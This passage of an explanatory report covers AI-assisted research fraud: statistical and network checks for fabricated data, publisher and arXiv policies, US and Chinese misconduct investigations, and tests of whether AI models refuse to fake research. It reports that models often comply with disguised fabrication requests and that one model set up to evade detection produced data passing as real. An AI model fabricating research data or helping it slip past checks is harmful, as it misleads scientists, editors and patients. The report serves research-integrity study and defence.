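One check counts how often each final digit appears. In a group of 300 adults, about 60 should have an age ending in 7 or 8, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 15. GPT-4's invented transplant patients had too many such ages. Uneven digits can have innocent causes, since nurses often round blood pressure to the nearest ten. Another check looks for repeated rows. Two patients may share an age and sex, but they are very unlikely to share 20 precise measurements, so identical rows suggest that someone copied data to enlarge the study. This check is less useful against a language model, which can write new values for every patient.

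Relationships between variables are harder to fake. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models reproduce them. Their purpose was legitimate, to make practice data that would not expose real patients' records. They gave three models summary statistics for 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures and instructed them to generate artificial patients with clinically plausible relationships between variables. Each model produced 1,000 artificial patients.

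Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the supplied averages almost exactly, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fairly close. The models were less accurate on the relationships between variables. The team compared 36 correlations, which measure how closely two variables rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. The average error was about 0.1 for each model, but the largest error was 0.26 for Gemini, 0.41 for GPT and 0.71 for Claude.

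A checker without the real records would find such errors harder to spot than the team did. Each model also made only one dataset, and none was set up to avoid detection. Taloni and colleagues did set up a model to avoid detection, and its data sometimes passed as real. Checking individual records works much better than checking averages, but passing the tests does not prove that the data are real.

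Simply asking authors for their data can expose problems. *Can I trust this paper?* describes how the journal editor T. Miyakawa requested the data behind 41 manuscripts whose results looked suspiciously beautiful. The authors withdrew 21 of them immediately, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results. The journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual records from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, and its editors found false data in 44 per cent of them, according to Mo and colleagues. These trials may not be typical of medical research, but the result shows how much editors can miss if they read only the manuscript.

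As AI makes it easier to invent measurements, the existence of a data file will be weaker evidence that the research is honest. Editors will need to check where the data came from, for example by comparing the file with records held by a hospital or laboratory.

### References, reviewers and author networks

References are among the easiest things to check automatically, but a working link does not prove that a reference is real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the 35 references it invented, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated papers. A checker must therefore compare the cited title and authors with those of the linked paper. BibCheck, a free online tool, looks for nonexistent or retracted references. Forgers can also use it before they submit, so false references will mostly expose people who skip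 this check.

Other clues come from how a manuscript reaches a journal, including near-identical author email addresses, as in the Pharmakon case, and suspiciously fast replies from suggested reviewers. A single journal cannot see that a mill has sent the same manuscript elsewhere, so publishers have to compare submissions with one another. Chatbots make this harder because they can reword every copy. They can also write a fake reviewer's report in good English.

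Paper mills have to advertise, which gives investigators another source of evidence. The social scientist Anna Abalkina and her colleagues searched the published literature for 4,407 titles of IEEE conference papers that suspected mills had advertised between 2021 and 2025. Nearly half had been published, according to *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (2026). This method works however well the paper is written, but a mill can defeat it by changing the title after the sale or advertising privately.

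Authors' histories are harder to change. Real co-authors usually have related expertise, while a mill may group together whoever paid. Dominy's example is an astronomy paper listing an oncologist and an oceanographer as co-authors. Leslie McIntosh, who investigated the Pharmakon network, compares checking authors' histories to checking a painting's provenance, the record of its past owners, which is harder to forge than the painting.

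Software can search for such patterns across thousands of authors. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) looks for tight groups whose members repeatedly publish together, and gives each author a score:

score = percentile for clustering × percentile for strength

Clustering measures how often an author's co-authors also write with one another, and strength measures how much the author publishes with them. Someone at the 99th percentile for clustering and the 98th for strength would score 0.97. The leader of a large honest collaboration might have many co-authors who rarely work together, and so would score lower. Another part of the program looks for papers with many citations from a small group and few from anyone else.

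A high score is only a reason to look more closely. A small research specialty can produce the same pattern because its few members work together and cite one another. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) acknowledges that its method can only estimate whether a group is a citation ring or a team of specialists. Mo and colleagues warn that signals based on authors and institutions are especially likely to cast unfair suspicion.

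Publishers often rely on several clues together. In August 2026, Sage retracted 34 papers from an engineering journal over suspected third-party involvement, problems with peer review, manipulated citations and odd language, including tortured phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026). A paper mill that cleaned up its prose would still leave signs of the other three problems.

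### Which clues will last longest?

The clues that will stay useful longest are those a forger cannot change alone. The author controls the text, references and averages, and can now revise them in minutes with AI. It is much harder to create ten years of earlier publications, or to get a hospital to falsely confirm that it treated invented patients.

Researchers who combine medical studies already use some evidence of this kind. For a Cochrane review of ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment, the reviewers checked whether each trial had ethics approval, whether it had been registered in advance, and whether its author group and results were plausible. Mo and colleagues report that these checks excluded more than 40 per cent of the candidate trials and materially changed the conclusions. Some excluded trials may have been honest but poorly documented, so this percentage should not be read as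 a rate of fraud.

Network checks work because a paper mill serves many customers and reuses the same journals, reviewers and contacts. They miss someone who forges a single study alone, because that person leaves none of these connections. The best available check for that kind of fraud is to trace the data back to the patients, samples or instruments.

### Will AI help checkers more than cheats?

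In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes (2025) expect AI to make it possible to check the entire scientific literature. They point to the Black Spatula Project, which is exploring whether AI models can find errors that human reviewers missed in published mathematical proofs. They think a full audit would uncover some fraud and much more routine work with ordinary mistakes. They also worry that people who want to discredit science could exploit the findings.

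A published paper stays the same while detection improves, so the software of 2026 may catch a fake that passed the software of 2020. AI is also good at tedious comparison. In *How AI will end science fraud* (2026), the journalist Leonid Schneider writes that AI can create convincing raw data from nothing, but that people can also train it to find tiny duplications in chemical measurements that otherwise look normal.

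Cheats have an advantage with new papers because they can test a manuscript against any public detector and revise it until it passes. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, argue that "every measure prompts a countermeasure". If journals required authors to register their plans in advance, for example, fraudsters could register thousands of possible analyses. Barnett and Spick also report that an AI agent can produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, without a human hypothesis. They see no way out of this escalation while institutions reward quantity over quality.

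AI will therefore probably help checkers more with the existing literature than with new submissions. Even there, finding suspect papers is only part of the work. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reported that the screener had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five tortured phrases and publishers had retracted only 2,900 of them. Any editor could read the evidence in those papers. Cases that rest on an improbable correlation or an unusual group of co-authors will take much longer to resolve.

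## What have journals and publishers changed?

Journals and publishers have written rules on AI, expanded their screening, asked authors for more of the evidence behind their results and restricted some kinds of paper. The clearest measured effect comes from Frontiers, which received over 70 per cent fewer papers of one formulaic type after it began requiring new evidence with them. For most other changes, publishers report how many manuscripts they check or reject, but not whether less fraud gets published.

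### Rules for authors

Some publishers restrict AI-generated images, in addition to the basic rules that an AI system cannot be an author and that authors must disclose its use. Since 2023 Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, has refused most AI-generated images and videos, citing copyright and research integrity. It makes exceptions for images from agencies it has contracts with, images in articles about AI, and images made with tools built on specific scientific data that others can check. Authors must label any image allowed under these exceptions.

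Such a ban keeps out illustrations like the rat figure, whose authors disclosed the tool they used. It does much less against fraud, because someone who presents a generated blot as a real experimental result will not ask for an exception.

Disclosure rules also do little to deter forgers, who gain nothing by declaring a chatbot and risk little by keeping quiet, since AI-text detectors cannot prove the omission. Honest authors who declare one may face extra questions from reviewers. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* found that the rules have not slowed AI-assisted writing. They do help editors when undeclared use comes to light, because a journal can act on the breach without proving that the results are false.

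In May 2026 arXiv, the largest preprint server, announced a penalty for unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as invented references or leftover chatbot remarks. One offence is enough, but a section chair must confirm the decision and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

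This rule is easier to enforce than a disclosure rule because the evidence is in the paper. It catches careless authors, but a forger who checks the references and deletes the remarks will escape. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) also doubts that arXiv's staff can apply it to so many papers. No one has published a measurement of its effect.

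### Screening and the STM Integrity Hub

Publishers once relied mainly on editors and reviewers to notice problems. Many now screen manuscripts at four points, according to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations. STM is the publishers' trade association, so it has an interest in showing that they are doing well.

- **At submission**, software checks email addresses, author identifiers, references, text and images.
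- **During peer review**, staff look for signs that someone is manipulating the reviews.
- **Before acceptance**, they check that the reviews were substantive and examine what the authors changed in revision.
- **After publication**, they follow up complaints from readers and from sites such as PubPeer.

Some publishers' integrity teams have grown from two or three people to more than 100. In March 2026 Elsevier extended its own screening tool to nearly 2,000 journals, as it announced in *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026).

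Publishers also share tools through the STM Integrity Hub, which opened in 2022 and mainly screens for paper-mill manuscripts. Elsevier and Springer Nature have contributed software to it, and smaller companies supply other tools. Each publisher decides how to respond to a warning. The table compares figures from STM (2025) and STM (2026).

| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts screened per month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
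| Publishers using the Hub | More than 35 | More than 50 |
| Screening tools | 15 | 20 |
| Manuscripts intercepted per month | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

The share of manuscripts intercepted fell from 0.8 to 0.5 per cent. The newer members may receive fewer fakes, or mills may have become better at avoiding the tools. STM may not have updated the last figure, since the June document still gives September 2025 as the date of its data.

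It is hard to judge whether 1,000 a month is a large share of the fakes. If 2 per cent of submissions were fake, as publishers have estimated, 200,000 manuscripts would include 4,000 fakes. STM does not report how many of the intercepted manuscripts were false alarms, and in its study of publishers' practices it lists false positives as a problem that still needs work.

Springer Nature reports in *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature* that its prevention team identified over 83,000 paper-mill papers in two years. That is about 3,500 a month at one publisher, more than three times the Hub's total for dozens of publishers. The two figures probably measure different things, so neither reliably shows how much fraud publishers stop.

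One of the Hub's tools compares manuscripts submitted to different publishers to find any that authors or mills have sent to several journals at once. In May 2024, 12 publishers were using it to screen 35,000 manuscripts a month, and about 1 per cent were duplicates, according to Elsevier's article *A community-driven boost for research integrity*. Some of these would have come from impatient authors who broke the rule against simultaneous submission but did not fabricate anything.

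The thousands of extra papers on public health datasets had all passed journals' checks, which Spick and colleagues take as evidence that publishers' existing tools may be inadequate. The Hub also reaches only a small part of the industry, which has thousands of publishers.

United2Act, another joint effort, began in October 2023 and has 58 member organisations, including publishers, universities and technology companies. According to United2Act, its first phase ended in June 2025 and produced guidance, publications and training materials. The second phase, due to run until 2027, covers education, the responsibilities of each group and outreach to research funders. United2Act does not screen manuscripts, so it has no detection figures, and nobody has shown that it has reduced paper mills' output.

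### Asking for the original evidence

Many biomedical journals now ask authors to submit the original images behind their figures. In a 2023 talk for the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), *Image Integrity screening in biomedical research publication*, Christopher advises journals to specify exactly what they will accept. For a blot, that means the whole unprocessed image with its size markers, and any repeats of the experiment. For a micrograph, it means an uncropped, high-resolution file with the correct date.

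Authors who cannot find an original picture sometimes offer a new one instead. Christopher warns that this is no substitute. A new picture may show that the authors can produce such a result now, but not that they had it when they wrote the paper.

A full blot lets a checker see more than a cropped one, including whether a band is in the right place for the protein's weight and whether neighbouring lanes came from the same experiment. A forger has to make all these details match the published figure.

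Luo and colleagues showed that experts could not recognise AI-altered figures, and proposed that journals require uncropped images and time-stamped photographs. Editors would also check each file's metadata, the hidden record of when and how a device made it, and flag any file without metadata. These checks would catch forgers who prepared only the published figure. But an image generator might also produce a convincing uncropped blot, and metadata can be false. Missing metadata is also weak evidence of forgery, because ordinary software often removes it when someone exports or sends a picture. The experiment with experts used figures from published studies, so it does not show how hard it is to fake raw files.

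The same is true of individual patient records. Editors at Miyakawa's journal and at *Anaesthesia* exposed many suspect papers by requesting data. These cases don't show how much fraud a routine data requirement prevents, because the journals weren't compared with similar ones that had no such requirement. Most of the cases also predate AI systems that can invent a whole dataset, sometimes well enough to pass as authentic.

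Publishers are therefore also trying to verify results closer to their source. Chris Graf of Springer Nature says in Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) that publishers are working with the companies that make western blot machines. If a machine added a digital signature to each image, for instance, a journal could tell whether anyone had later altered the image, but not whether the right sample was in the machine.

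### Limits on papers from public datasets

Since July 2024, Frontiers has rejected Mendelian randomization studies based on public health data unless the authors add independent validation or data from their own institution. Submissions of these studies fell by 61 per cent in the first month and by more than 70 per cent by September 2025, according to *Cutting through fast-churn science*. Submissions based on NHANES kept growing into 2025, and that year Frontiers made the requirement explicit for all papers built on simple queries of public data. By September 2025 it had rejected 5,513 Mendelian randomization studies, as well as 1,382 NHANES papers since May.

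The drop was so large and sudden that the rule probably caused it. But the figures come from the publisher and cover only its own journals, so they do not show that authors wrote fewer of these papers. Some may have sent them elsewhere, as paper mills do when a journal stops being useful. Across all publishers, there were still far more papers using FinnGen, a common data source for such studies, in 2025 than in 2022.

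Requiring validation makes sense statistically. If an author took the 12,000 or so chance links expected among 700 unrelated variables and tested them again in an independent dataset, only about one in 40 would be significant again and point in the same direction:

244,650 × 0.05 × 0.025 ≈ 306

An author who dredged both datasets could still find a few hundred false links, and the check would not catch a bias that affected both. The rule also tempts authors who have no data of their own to have a language model invent some, which would turn a weak but honest analysis into fabrication.

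The non-profit publisher PLOS has also tightened its standards for submissions that use public health and social science databases. Its editors now assess the research question and the age of the dataset, and authors should submit a completed STROBE checklist, which lists what a report of an observational study should contain. PLOS has not reported how this has affected submissions.

The *Journal of Global Health* asks for explanations instead. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, require authors to provide five things:

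1. A list of every paper based on such a dataset that each co-author has published in the past three years.
2. An explanation of what makes the study original.
3. A list of earlier papers that asked similar questions of the same data.
4. An account of how they corrected for multiple testing.
5. A statement of how far they used chatbots, and for which parts of the paper.

Katanoda and Goto object that AI can produce such explanations too. This seriously weakens the second and fourth items, because a chatbot can easily write a plausible case for originality or describe a correction that nobody made. It matters less for the two lists, because an editor can compare them with a publication database. A co-author with 30 similar papers in three years has to disclose them or leave a false statement on record. Rudan and colleagues accept that the system depends on honest answers. They planned to review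 how well it worked after a year, but no results have appeared.

All these rules burden honest researchers. Public datasets let people in poorer countries do research they could not otherwise afford, and Rudan and colleagues warn editors against suspecting authors because of where they work. Rumi Chunara, who sometimes uses public data in her research at New York University, considers the new policies reasonable. In NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, she says checklists like the *Journal of Global Health*'s take a lot of time but "make for good-quality work". A requirement for new data is harder to meet, especially for researchers who chose a public dataset because they lacked the money to collect their own.

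Some researchers would also restrict access to data. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices*, point out that open data help others check for fraud but also supply the material for AI-assisted papers. Spick and colleagues favour controlled access, with researchers registering each analysis in advance. More radically, they suggest treating simple associations in public data as already available online and therefore not worth publishing. Access controls alone may achieve little, since several of the datasets with unexpected growth in papers already require an application or a licence.

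### arXiv's cap on submissions

Preprint servers are more exposed than journals to a flood of papers because they post work without peer review. At arXiv, volunteers check only that a submission meets basic scholarly standards. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 requests for support, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

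arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped accepting most computer science review articles and opinion pieces unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address had been enough. Since 1 October 2026 it has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls this limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

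Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. A cap suits this problem well because it affects very few people who write at an ordinary pace.

The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting. A paper mill with many customers could do the same. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit also holds back researchers who use AI to do sound work faster, and that rejected papers count towards it.

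In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 per cent more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent. Submissions had grown by almost 3 per cent a month over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too short to tell. The total also does not measure changes in the moderators' workload or the quality of the papers.

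### Retractions and the cost of correction

Once a journal has published a fake, removing it takes much longer than rejecting it would have. Publishers usually follow procedures from COPE, whose members produce more than 14,500 journals. The publishers gather evidence, consult the editors and contact the authors and their institutions. STM reports that a clear case of plagiarism may take weeks, but a dispute involving several authors or a university inquiry can take months or years. Some of the delay protects people who may be innocent. Volunteers who report problems complain that publishers are slow and reveal too little about the outcome.

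Journals can act quickly when the fault is obvious and public. The paper with the rat figure was retracted within three days. Less visible cases can wait indefinitely, and publishers had retracted fewer than a third of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues traced.

There is little sign that correction is keeping up with the growth in publishing. STM counts 2,227 retractions in 2025, up from 1,715 in 2020. The number of papers published each year rose faster, from 4.4 million to 6.3 million, so retractions fell from 3.9 to 3.5 per 10,000 new papers. The comparison is rough because journals often retract papers years after publishing them.

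In the largest clean-up so far, Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, many of them from special issues run by guest editors. Mass retractions can remove many fake papers at once, but they also make annual retraction totals a poor guide to the amount of fraud, since one publisher's decision can multiply the figure.

Stricter checks can also reduce a publisher's revenue. Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi's special issues for about three months while it dealt with the problem, and reported that this had cost it $9 million in revenue. Publishers that charge authors for each accepted paper immediately lose a fee whenever they reject one, and investigating an old paper takes staff time but brings in no income. Ignoring fraud can cost them more in the end, because an index may drop the journal and authors may then stop submitting to it, but this may never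 happen.

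## How do universities, integrity offices and funders investigate suspected AI fabrication?

The researcher's employer normally investigates suspected fabrication, because it can search the laboratory and question the staff. In the United States, the employer follows a federal procedure and must show that misconduct is more likely than not. If an AI system produced an image or dataset from scratch, investigators have no original to find, so they must establish whether the experiment took place. Under US guidance from August 2026, they should not rely on AI detectors alone. In some prominent cases in 2026, Chinese universities punished authors within days or weeks. Neither country's procedure does much about the companies that sell papers.

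### Why the employer investigates

A journal can retract a paper, but it can't seize a notebook or interview a technician, so it often waits for an institution with those powers to investigate. In April 2026, *Science Translational Medicine* withdrew a 2021 breast cancer study after a joint investigation by three US universities found image falsification, according to Retraction Watch's *“Game-changer” breast cancer study retracted as Indiana researcher out of his post* (2026).

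The Department of Health and Human Services gives institutions the main responsibility for investigating suspected misconduct in research that the Public Health Service supports. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews their work and can step in at any time. ORI can make its own finding, but the institution's finding stands even if ORI makes none.

### A US case from allegation to sanction

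Suppose a reader tells a US university that a western blot in one of its federally funded papers looks AI-made. Under the department's current rule, the case would go through these stages:

1. **Assessment.** The university's research integrity officer checks whether the complaint describes possible misconduct, whether the rule covers the research, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. A remark that the blot "looks odd" might fail the last test. A complaint that a band is in the wrong place for the protein's weight would probably pass.
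2. **Inquiry.** The university secures the research records, if possible before it tells the accused researcher or at the same time. It then decides whether the allegation may have substance. It has 90 days, or longer if it documents the reasons, and cannot make a finding of misconduct at this stage.
3. **Investigation.** This must begin within 30 days of the decision to investigate. Investigators examine the records, interview the accused, the complainant and other witnesses, and follow up signs of misconduct in other work. The accused sees the draft report and the evidence behind it, and has 30 days to comment. The university must finish within 180 days unless ORI grants an extension.
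4. **Decision.** A senior official, who cannot also be the research integrity officer, decides whether misconduct occurred and what the university will do about it.
5. **Federal review.** ORI examines the record and can close the case, settle it or make its own finding.

Without extensions, the inquiry and investigation can take up to 300 days (90 + 30 + 180). The assessment has no fixed time limit, but the officer must act promptly.

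The university must prove the whole charge, including the researcher's state of mind, by a preponderance of the evidence. This means showing that the allegation is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Researchers must prove any separate defence they raise, but the university must weigh credible evidence of honest error when deciding whether it has proved its case.

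The department can require a retraction or correction, supervise the researcher's grants, bar the researcher from advisory work and try to recover the money spent. A ban on receiving federal funds requires a separate procedure. The researcher has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, who reviews the existing record and makes a recommendation to a senior health official.

A case can proceed without a published paper. ORI, for example, found that a former assistant professor had committed misconduct in research included in two grant applications. The conduct must normally have occurred within six years of the allegation, but an older case can go ahead if the researcher has since reused or cited the suspect data in a way that could benefit them, or if public health may be at risk.

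### What the rules say about AI

The department's definitions of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism do not mention AI, so inventing a blot is fabrication whether or not the researcher used an image generator. The rule's introduction does mention AI, as a technology that can help detect falsified images.

The National Science Foundation funds much of US research outside medicine. For awards from 8 December 2025, its definition of research misconduct explicitly covers misconduct committed with the help of tools, "including artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools", as quoted in Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*.

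In a joint notice in May 2026, the National Institutes of Health and ORI said that generating data with AI and claiming another origin could be fabrication or falsification, and that altering an image with AI without full disclosure could be falsification (NIH, 2026). They also warned that presenting invented references as real could be data fabrication.

ORI's later guidance, published on 14 August 2026 according to the office's *Guidance Documents*, is narrower on references. The consulting firm Ankura explains in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance* (2026) that an invented reference may fall outside the definition of fabrication unless the references are research data, as they can be in a literature review. Resnik and Hosseini drew the same distinction. A university that followed only the May notice might treat invented references in a carelessly written introduction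 as possible fabrication, when they are more likely a breach of publishing rules.

The UK Research Integrity Office, an advisory body, published *Embracing AI with integrity* (2025), a practical guide for researchers that includes what funders and employers require of people who use AI. The guide aims to prevent problems and is not itself an investigated case.

### Proving that an experiment never happened

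If a researcher has retouched a blot, investigators may find the original on a laboratory computer and show exactly what changed. A blot that AI made from scratch has no original. Investigators can instead look for the traces that a real experiment would have left, such as:

- the file that the imaging machine saved, and the machine's own log
- notebook entries from the time of the experiment
- leftover samples in the freezer
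- orders for the antibodies or animals that the paper describes

The department's rule helps with this search because its definition of research records includes raw data and laboratory notebooks. Universities can also copy data from shared instruments. An instrument's log is useful because the accused researcher may not have sole control of it.

A missing notebook is weak evidence of fabrication, because someone may have been careless or a student may have taken it home. A complete log with no entry for the day of the supposed experiment is much stronger evidence, because it contradicts the researcher's account. The same is true if the laboratory never bought the necessary antibody and nobody can name a colleague who supplied it.

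Refusing to produce research records or deliberately destroying them can count as evidence of misconduct, but missing records alone do not prove it. If a researcher says that a hard drive failed five years ago, investigators may therefore find it hard to prove fabrication or rule it out.

### Detector scores and chat logs as evidence

ORI tells institutions to look for proof "beyond the use of AI detectors alone". Under this guidance, according to Ankura, a detector score is a lead that investigators have to confirm with records, testimony or forensic analysis. The guidance sets no minimum reliability for detectors.

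A simple calculation shows why a score may add little. If investigators start with some estimate of the odds that an image is fake, a flag changes it as follows:

odds after the flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

In Gosselin's test on blots, the detector Is It AI? flagged 46 of 48 fakes and 22 of 48 genuine images, so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 46/22, or about 2.1. Investigators who had put the probability of a fake at 20 per cent would raise it to 34 per cent. To end up above 50 per cent, they would have to start above about 32 per cent. Committees don't normally calculate this way, and other detectors have different error rates, but investigators would still need to rely mainly on other evidence.

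A chat log could reveal much more. A request for invented measurements that match a desired result would be direct evidence of intent, while a request to correct the English in a real results section could support the researcher's defence. But Ankura warns that chat histories may be stored on personal devices or an outside company's servers, and may not last. Universities may therefore struggle to recover them. The guidance does not specify which AI material universities should keep.

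The consequences of deleting a chat are also unclear. The department's provision on destroyed records covers records "documenting the questioned research". A conversation in which someone invented data may not qualify, because there was no research to document. Universities can still collect the chat as other evidence, and may draw their own conclusions if a researcher deleted it.

Official findings in at least one case involving suspected AI images have so far relied on more traditional evidence. Central South University's November 2026 notice lists experiment records, original data, submission records and interviews, according to China Ningbo Net's *中南大学通报湘雅二医院、湘雅医院AI论文争议* (2026). The notice does not mention chat logs or detector scores.

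### The risk to an innocent researcher

The US procedure protects the accused in several ways. The university must limit who learns their identity until it reaches a final decision. If it finds no misconduct, it must make reasonable efforts to restore their reputation when they ask and it is appropriate. These protections are weaker if the accusation began on social media, because the accused person's name is already public.

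Ankura notes that a clear account of how a researcher used AI can be relevant to their defence, though disclosure does not rule out a finding of misconduct. Keeping the raw files is probably better protection, since they can show that the experiment took place.

Funders can also act before an investigation ends. NIH does not consider grant applications that AI has substantially developed. If it detects such use after making an award, it may refer the case to ORI while "simultaneously taking enforcement actions", according to the policy quoted in Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*. These actions can include withholding future awards and suspending or ending the grant.

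### Fast inquiries and heavy penalties in China

On 17 November 2026 an official at the Hunan provincial science department told Beijing News that the authorities had ordered the Second Xiangya Hospital to investigate the microplastics paper with the suspicious rulers, and that the department would also check for misconduct. The hospital said it had already begun an inquiry.

Central South University, to which the hospital belongs, announced its findings on that paper and two others two days later. It had called in experts from the field, and its committee on academic conduct had reviewed their conclusions. The penalties, as China Ningbo Net reports them, were:

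| Researchers | Employment and career | Publicly funded research |
|---|---|---|
| Two found most at fault | Lower professional grade, and a five-year ban on promotion, prizes, talent programmes and recruiting graduate students | Ten-year ban |
| Two others | The same five-year ban, without the lower grade | Five-year ban |
| Remaining authors concerned | Formal warning talk | None announced |

The notice gives conclusions but not the evidence for each one, so outsiders cannot judge whether the quick inquiry was thorough. It omits the researchers' full names but includes the titles of their papers, so the researchers are easy to identify.

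Other inquiries in 2026 also followed public accusations. In late March and early April, a blogger released videos alleging fraud in a *Nature* paper from Tongji University in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *Nature Retracts Two Papers by Chinese Scientists Following Blogger's Fraud Crusade* (2026) reports that the university announced an investigation on 16 April and had punished two authors by 6 May. *Nature* retracted the paper on 30 July, citing numerical data that were unusually similar within and between figures.

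Tongji dismissed the first author, who had obtained and processed the data. It removed the senior author as dean, demoted him two professional ranks and barred him for 24 months from promotions, pay rises, awards and funding applications, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Tongji University punishes top cancer researcher Wang Ping for misconduct*. It blamed him for failing to supervise the data properly.

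Shanghai University reached a similar result in June, when it ended a postdoctoral researcher's employment and removed a dean. Its inquiry found that the researcher had done all the data processing for nine disputed figures (Zou, 2026, *Shanghai University removes dean for fabricating data*). In May, Nankai University had dismissed one researcher and removed a dean from administrative duties over a paper published in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *Nankai University researchers disciplined following investigation*).

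Caixin Global's *Top Chinese Cancer Doctor Accused of Academic Fraud in Paper Mill Scandal* (2026) reports that universities typically dismiss first authors, while corresponding authors, who are usually more senior, lose administrative posts and face temporary bans. The lighter penalty for senior researchers may be fair if the junior researcher invented the data alone, but it could encourage them to demand striking results without asking how their staff obtained them.

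In November 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main research funder, barred two researchers listed as authors on a 2019 heart-imaging paper from applying for its grants for five years. It found that they had been involved in buying or selling papers, had used someone else to submit the work and had cited another scientist's grant without permission. In a separate case that year, the foundation banned a researcher for five years for several offences, including buying or selling experimental data.

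The pressure has continued, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "China intensifies crackdown on misconduct" in October.

### Where investigations fall short

A university that investigates its own staff has an interest in the result, because a finding of misconduct can damage its reputation and cost it grant money, particularly if the accused is a dean. The US rule requires universities to keep people with unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest out of a case, and ORI published further guidance on this in September 2026. But replacing a committee member does not remove the university's own interest. ORI can have the department take over if a university fails to comply with the rule.

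The accused now receives transcripts of witness interviews, which helps them answer the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* warns that sharing them could discourage junior scientists from testifying against senior colleagues. In a case about AI-generated data, a junior colleague may be the only witness who knows that nobody ran the experiment.

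ORI reported only two misconduct cases in 2025, according to Travis in *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. An official had earlier explained that the office's output depends on how many allegations it receives, whether they involve misconduct and how complex they are. Universities may also find misconduct without a federal finding, so the figure does not count all US research fraud. It does suggest that someone who fabricates research is unlikely to be named in a federal notice.

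Paper mills are largely beyond the reach of these procedures. The US rule applies to people and organisations that apply for or receive Public Health Service support, which a company selling manuscripts doesn't need. Even a customer who pays to be named as an author on an otherwise sound paper may not have committed misconduct. A grant ban like the Chinese foundation's punishes customers who need research money but doesn't directly penalise the seller.

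ORI must refer possible civil or criminal fraud to the Justice Department, the health department's inspector general or another investigative body. A referral could lead to legal action if, for example, someone used papers bought from a paper mill to obtain a federal grant. To act against the mill, prosecutors would have to identify the people behind it, who may live in another country, and show that they took part in the fraud.

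## Do AI models refuse to help with research misconduct?

AI models usually refuse a blatant request to fake research, but they often help when the same request looks like routine scientific work. In a test of 16 models, the refusal rate fell from 79.4 per cent for the most blatant requests to 28.3 per cent for the most disguised. Newer models generally refuse more, and Anthropic's Claude models have resisted these requests best. Adding a short instruction can sharply increase refusals, but it also makes models refuse honest researchers more often.

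### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on text, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's training and testing, names two methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. In both, the model writes answers, people or another AI system judge them, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the judges prefer a refusal when someone asks for invented measurements, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

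A refusal is therefore a learned tendency, not a fixed rule. The same training also rewards helpfulness, which can lead a model to comply, and a model may fail to apply what it learned to an unfamiliar kind of request. Meguimtsop and Acuna cite earlier research that blamed both weaknesses for failures of safety training.

Companies can add other protections, such as a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message) or a classifier (a separate program that can block an exchange). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes extra safeguards for high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone who wants a fake dataset on knee surgery would probably face only the model's training and its system prompt.

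Researchers test refusals by sending a model improper requests and counting how many it declines. They should also send legitimate ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the improper requests. Another language model usually grades the answers, because there are often thousands of them.

### Why fraud can look like ordinary work

Honest researchers ask for most of the things a forger needs. They often want a shorter methods section, for example, but the shorter version is misleading if it omits a fact readers need to interpret the results. If the user doesn't mention that fact, the model cannot detect the omission.

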